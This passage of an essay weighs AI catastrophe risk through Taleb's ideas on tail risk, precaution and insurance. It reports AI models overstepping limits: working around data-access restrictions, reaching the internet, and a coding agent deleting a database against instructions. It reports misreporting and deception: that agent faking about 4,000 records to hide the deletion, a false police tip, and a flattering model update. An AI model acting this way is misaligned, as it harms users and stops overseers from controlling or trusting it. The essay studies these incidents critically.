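A critic of the analogy could reply that an option seller's losses stay hidden for years, while AI systems fail all the time and in public, so developers can learn from these failures before anything terrible happens.

In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that AI safety should be "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve when exposed to shocks. They recommend stress tests in simulations or small-scale settings, where developers can recover from failures and learn from them. They also think that passing a fixed set of tests gives developers a false sense of security, because the world keeps changing afterward. Their claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable is less convincing. The theorem behind it shows that one can construct a mistaken picture of the world under which the best-looking plan is disastrous, so it proves only that such failures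 are possible.

Frequent small failures can coexist with a hidden large one. Suppose a monthly bet gains 3 units with probability 69%, loses 3 with probability 30%, and loses 150 with probability 1%. A player who has not yet lost 150 will have seen many small losses and will be gaining about 1.2 units a month on average. But the bet's true average is a loss of 0.33 units a month, and its skewness is about −9.4, close to that of the original bet. Studying the small losses will help him only if they have something in common with the large one.

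Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes small failures in which Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In some cases a model worked around a restriction on access to data. Anthropic found that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified the agencies.

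The report supports the critic in some ways, because Anthropic's response was the opposite of normalization of deviance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. According to Cotra, both Anthropic and OpenAI also reported slowing down some training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents at several companies.

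But the failures were not public when they happened. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that a model sent false information to a public agency on July 18, and that neither the agency nor Anthropic knew until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. The agency called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay, in which the company's first search missed an incident from January 2026 that it found only in August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

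Delays of this length barely change the arithmetic for large disasters. If the last seven of 60 apparently clean months might still turn out badly, the player's 10% belief falls to 6.1% instead of 5.7%, and people would probably notice a catastrophe sooner than a stray message. The delays do more to weaken the claim that developers learn from small failures, since they cannot learn from failures they have not noticed. A missing safeguard can be even harder to notice. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in a filter against dangerous misuse, and a record of disasters alone would not show that gap.

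### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Bowman and colleagues reached their rating by argument and judgment, but some researchers want to calculate the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests. Schwarzer and Niekum explain why this is difficult in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). If one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. By the 3/*n* rule, a million tests without a failure are compatible with as many as 30,000 failures in those ten billion prompts.

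Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way around this in 2025, which Schwarzer and Niekum describe and build on. Researchers score each test input by how close it comes to causing a failure, for example by calculating the probability of a harmful response even when the model gives a harmless one. They then plot how quickly high scores become rarer, fit a straight line to the highest scores on a logarithmic scale, and extend the line.

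Suppose one test prompt in 10 scores above 1, one in 100 above 2, and one in 1,000 above 3. Each extra point makes a score ten times rarer, so the highest score among a million prompts should be about 6. Jones and colleagues showed that such forecasts often work. The forecasts use the near misses in a clean record, which a simple count of disasters leaves out.

The forecast fails if the tail changes shape further out. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind that scores 9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, but a million prompts will contain about ten. The forecast is still 6, but the true maximum is at least 9. Schwarzer and Niekum found the same kind of error on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven language models they tested, the method underestimated the model's highest probability of beginning its answer with an offensive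 word.

The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Random variation among the highest test scores usually makes it too high. Curvature in the tail of the score distribution can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of input missing from the test makes it too low. A better forecasting formula can't always help because, as in Taleb's objection to clean records, scores on common inputs may contain little information about scores on rare ones.

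Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group representing the test and a large group representing deployment. They adjust the model so that a forecast from the small group matches the worst scores in the large one, and block adjustments that would achieve this by making the model riskier. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model directly to lower its risk. In a simple simulated world with rare traps, their method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of about 3.

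These results are encouraging, but they come from small problems. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, and revealing a password is much less serious than a catastrophe. Someone must also decide beforehand what to score, so the method cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

Another approach is to test mostly on inputs likely to cause failures, then correct for how rare those inputs are. This can be accurate, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

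*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure by tracking the structure the model acquires during training. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. Neither step would require an example of the model behaving catastrophically.

ARC starts from the conjecture that for any computation with random inputs, some estimate based on how the computation works is at least as good as one from random sampling. Matching random sampling would not be enough for very rare failures, because sampling will usually find none. ARC had also conjectured that such an estimate could always do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this is true in several cases but false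 in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The counterexample does not rule out a large improvement for the particular systems that companies deploy, but ARC cannot count on one in every case.

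## Whether AI losses could be ruinous, and who would bear them

No method can yet reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but Taleb thinks the estimate hardly matters when the loss would be ruinous, meaning that there is no recovery from it. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that society should refuse any genuine risk of ruin, however small the risk looks each time.

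### Small risks taken many times

Someone who takes a 0.1% chance of ruin once will almost certainly survive. If they take it 1,000 times, their chance of surviving falls to about 37% (0.999 to the power 1,000), and after 5,000 times it is below 1%. They could carry on after an ordinary loss and earn the money back, but ruin would prevent them from continuing and making any later gains.

Taleb and colleagues add that harm lasting forever is infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and want the people proposing an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They think doubts about the science are a reason for more caution, because a less certain forecast leaves more room for extreme outcomes.

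Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because an accident damages one region, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

Continuing to use a technology that could cause ruin makes ruin inevitable if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if people make the technology safer fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

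The total risk also depends on whether each exposure is a new gamble. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases (35 at 2% each).

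But a 2% risk can also express uncertainty about a single fact. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and think catastrophic misalignment is a risk of this type. If they are right, releasing 35 similar models doesn't mean taking a separate 2% risk 35 times, because either all of them are dangerous or none are. The risk accumulates if each new model introduces a new uncertainty, as a much more capable one could.

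### The risks of holding back

Some critics reply that doing nothing can be ruinous too. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a post by Alan Forrester on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, takes up the physicist David Deutsch's objection that the precautionary principle assumes people can live safely with the knowledge they already have. According to this objection, existing knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilization, and people need new knowledge to correct them. Forrester notes that the Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population, and that learning to manipulate genes might help prevent something similar.

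Another objection, raised on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, is that the benefits of genetically modified crops might also be infinite, or at least very large. If both the costs and the benefits are infinite, comparing them gives no answer.

Even someone who cares only about avoiding ruin may have reason to take a risk. Suppose that without advanced AI, civilization faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year from wars, pandemics and other causes. It would have a 90.5% chance of surviving a century. If developing AI carried a one-off 2% chance of ruin but then halved the yearly risk, the chance of surviving the century would rise to 93.2%. Waiting ten years to reduce the one-off risk to 1% would raise it slightly more, to 93.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why caution can support delaying a technology without supporting a permanent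 ban.

### Taleb's exception for AI

Taleb has declined to apply his principle to AI. In his interview with Walker, probably from 2024, he said that people can shut down a computer and that AI was many steps away from being autonomous. Walker asked what should happen if AI could automate AI research and so improve itself. Taleb answered, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He also said that nobody can stop research, and that he and his coauthors object to releasing modified organisms into nature but not to studying them.

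By late 2026 AI had met part of Walker's condition. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. AI was still worse than people at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals, and the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research.

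Taleb's answer to Walker therefore implies that constraints are due soon, if not already. Waiting for a capability is more defensible than waiting for a disaster, since his paper says that evidence of ruin comes too late. But waiting for a capability works only if someone notices it in time and can still stop the system.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) offers some evidence that a company can stop its own AI development. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

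This supports Taleb's point about shutting down computers, though only for computers that one company controls. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it. The 35 seconds are also counted from the order, and developers have sometimes taken months to notice a model's misbehavior. The incident also weakens Taleb's distinction between research and release, because the research model reached the internet before any public release. An AI system under development may be able to affect the outside world much more than a modified plant in a sealed laboratory can.

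Taleb's later warnings about AI share prices are a separate matter, because a crash in those shares could ruin investors without any AI system doing anything dangerous. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build AI more cheaply, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia plunged. Fortune (2025) reported that Taleb called the fall "very little" given the industry's risks. In February 2026 he said that the rally in AI shares was fragile and that software companies could go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* Taleb advises Universa, a hedge fund that sells protection against market crashes, so he has a professional interest in such warnings.

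### Many failures at once

Whether AI accidents stay local depends partly on whether they happen independently. Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail in a typical month, and more than 25 almost never will. If they share a fault that makes them all fail together, the average is still 10, but about 99 months in 100 will have no failures and the other will have 1,000. The owner of machines with this shared fault would see the same long clean record as a player of the monthly bet.

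Statisticians measure the spread of such outcomes by their variance, the square of the standard deviation. For *n* machines that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two machines' failures. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 when all the machines fail together. With 1,000 machines, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, from 3.1 failures to 10.4.

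Most road accidents happen independently of one another. Waymo, the driverless-car company, analyzed more than 270 million miles of driving through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). A record this long is strong evidence about ordinary crashes, because almost every mile is a new chance to have one.

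It is weaker evidence about faults in the software that the cars share, because many miles amount to only one test of a fault that appears in a rare situation. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company reported no collisions or injuries. Shared software also lets a company correct every car once it has found a fix.

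Companies that use AI share models in a similar way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering, and the company withdrew the update a week later. Many developers keep a backup from another provider, which reduces the danger. But *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) cites research suggesting that leading models already share about 60% of their errors, so the backup may make the same mistake.

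Hatmi's essay, written for a student risk-management prize at Cambridge, models what shared errors could do to an organization of 200 employees. In the model, AI hiring tools select increasingly similar people, and employees follow AI advice even when it is wrong. Conditions are normal in 92% of quarters. In the other 8%, the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock strikes, so many people make the same mistake when good judgment matters most.

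Average errors fall by 38% and productivity rises by 54% compared with using no AI. But the 99th-percentile quarterly loss, a level exceeded in only one quarter in a hundred, rises by 56%, or by 94% after allowing for the greater volume of work. Using different AI providers in different parts of the organization reduces this worst-case exposure by about 15%. Requiring employees to record their own judgment before consulting the AI reduces it by 36%, but also lowers output.

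Hatmi calls the simulation "a stress test, not a forecast". The 8% figure comes from failure rates in large IT projects, and Hatmi assumes that AI errors coincide with outside shocks. Hatmi also claims that the model understates the risk, but lists as a limitation evidence that social influence can make groups more accurate.

The model shows how AI could improve an average while worsening the tail, but its bad quarters are not especially rare or clearly ruinous. With an 8% chance of a bad quarter each time, about half of organizations would have one within two years, so managers would soon learn about the risk.

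### The climber and the chalk

Learning from early failures is harder if safety measures delay them until AI is more powerful. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her means she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

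The argument about AI has the same structure. If a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and safety measures let AI become more powerful before it first fails, then those measures make the expected outcome worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for people who reject the conclusion, and consider three ways to resolve it.

An optimist can argue that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so failure isn't certain. The counterargument is that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage doesn't, and that a brief lapse could cause a disaster.

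Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. They accept that this sometimes helps. Handles fixed to the rock would let her climb higher and also slow her fall. But they doubt that such protection can keep up with AI's growing power, and some harm, such as death, cannot be undone.

The third reply is that people might learn from the first failure, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh it. Preventing a smaller disaster is also worthwhile even if a larger one will happen anyway. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but it still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent the later ones.

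The argument depends heavily on the possibility that an early disaster would stop AI companies, as broken bones stop a climber. But the companies might carry on, and then removing safety measures would only have added another disaster. The argument depends just as much on failure being certain. If it isn't, a measure that halves the chance of ever having a disaster is worth having unless it more than doubles the expected damage if one happens. Still, the argument is a fair warning about measures that merely suppress small failures while companies use AI for increasingly dangerous tasks.

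Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to come while the stakes are still low. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that new methods take decades to spread through the economy because organizations must change how they work. Factories, for example, took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will trust a system with critical tasks only after it has worked well on less important ones.

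Individual companies can give AI too much access too early, even when the economy as a whole adopts it slowly. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that had access to a live database. Although it was instructed to make no changes, it deleted the database and created about 4,000 fake records to cover this up.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is resilience, or preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. They recommend early warning systems, reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defenses for targets AI might attack. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone relying on it. But they concede that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Resilience is a good response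 to disasters people can recover from, but it offers little protection against extinction.

### Consent and insurance

The people who decide to release AI would share some of these losses. An executive has skin in the game, in Taleb's sense, because human extinction would kill them, but it would also kill the other eight billion people, who did not make the decision.

Häggström compares this with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. It would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asks the people he would put at risk.

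Medicine requires each patient's informed consent, but this rule does not extend easily to technologies that affect everyone. No large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but without one, some people would face risks they had refused. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This would be an improvement, though voters in one country cannot consent for people in another.

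For smaller disasters, bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. Hatmi assumes that an AI startup would absorb about 10% of its worst-case loss, a medium-sized firm 60% and a large corporation all of it. Clients and investors would bear the rest. Whatever the true percentages, a company with few assets cannot pay for a very large loss.

Insurance could cover some of the gap, and higher premiums for dangerous uses could make companies pay for risk before a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do this on a large scale. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the idea. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

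Over the same two years the total number of incidents roughly quadrupled, and the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, saying they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average loss per incident rises more than fivefold, the expected loss per use goes up.

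Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Trout and colleagues report that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. Even so, as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI. Specialist AI policies had limits of no more than $50 million.

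Insurers sometimes exclude a risk because they cannot estimate it, or because one event could produce thousands of claims at once, so an exclusion does not show that a catastrophe is likely. An exclusion can also make a company more careful, since the company must pay for its own mistakes. But if the losses exceed the company's assets, the people it has harmed bear the rest.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. No insurer or government could compensate anyone for extinction, but Trout and colleagues think governments would have to cover most of the other losses above $50 billion, so taxpayers would pay for risks that companies had chosen to take.
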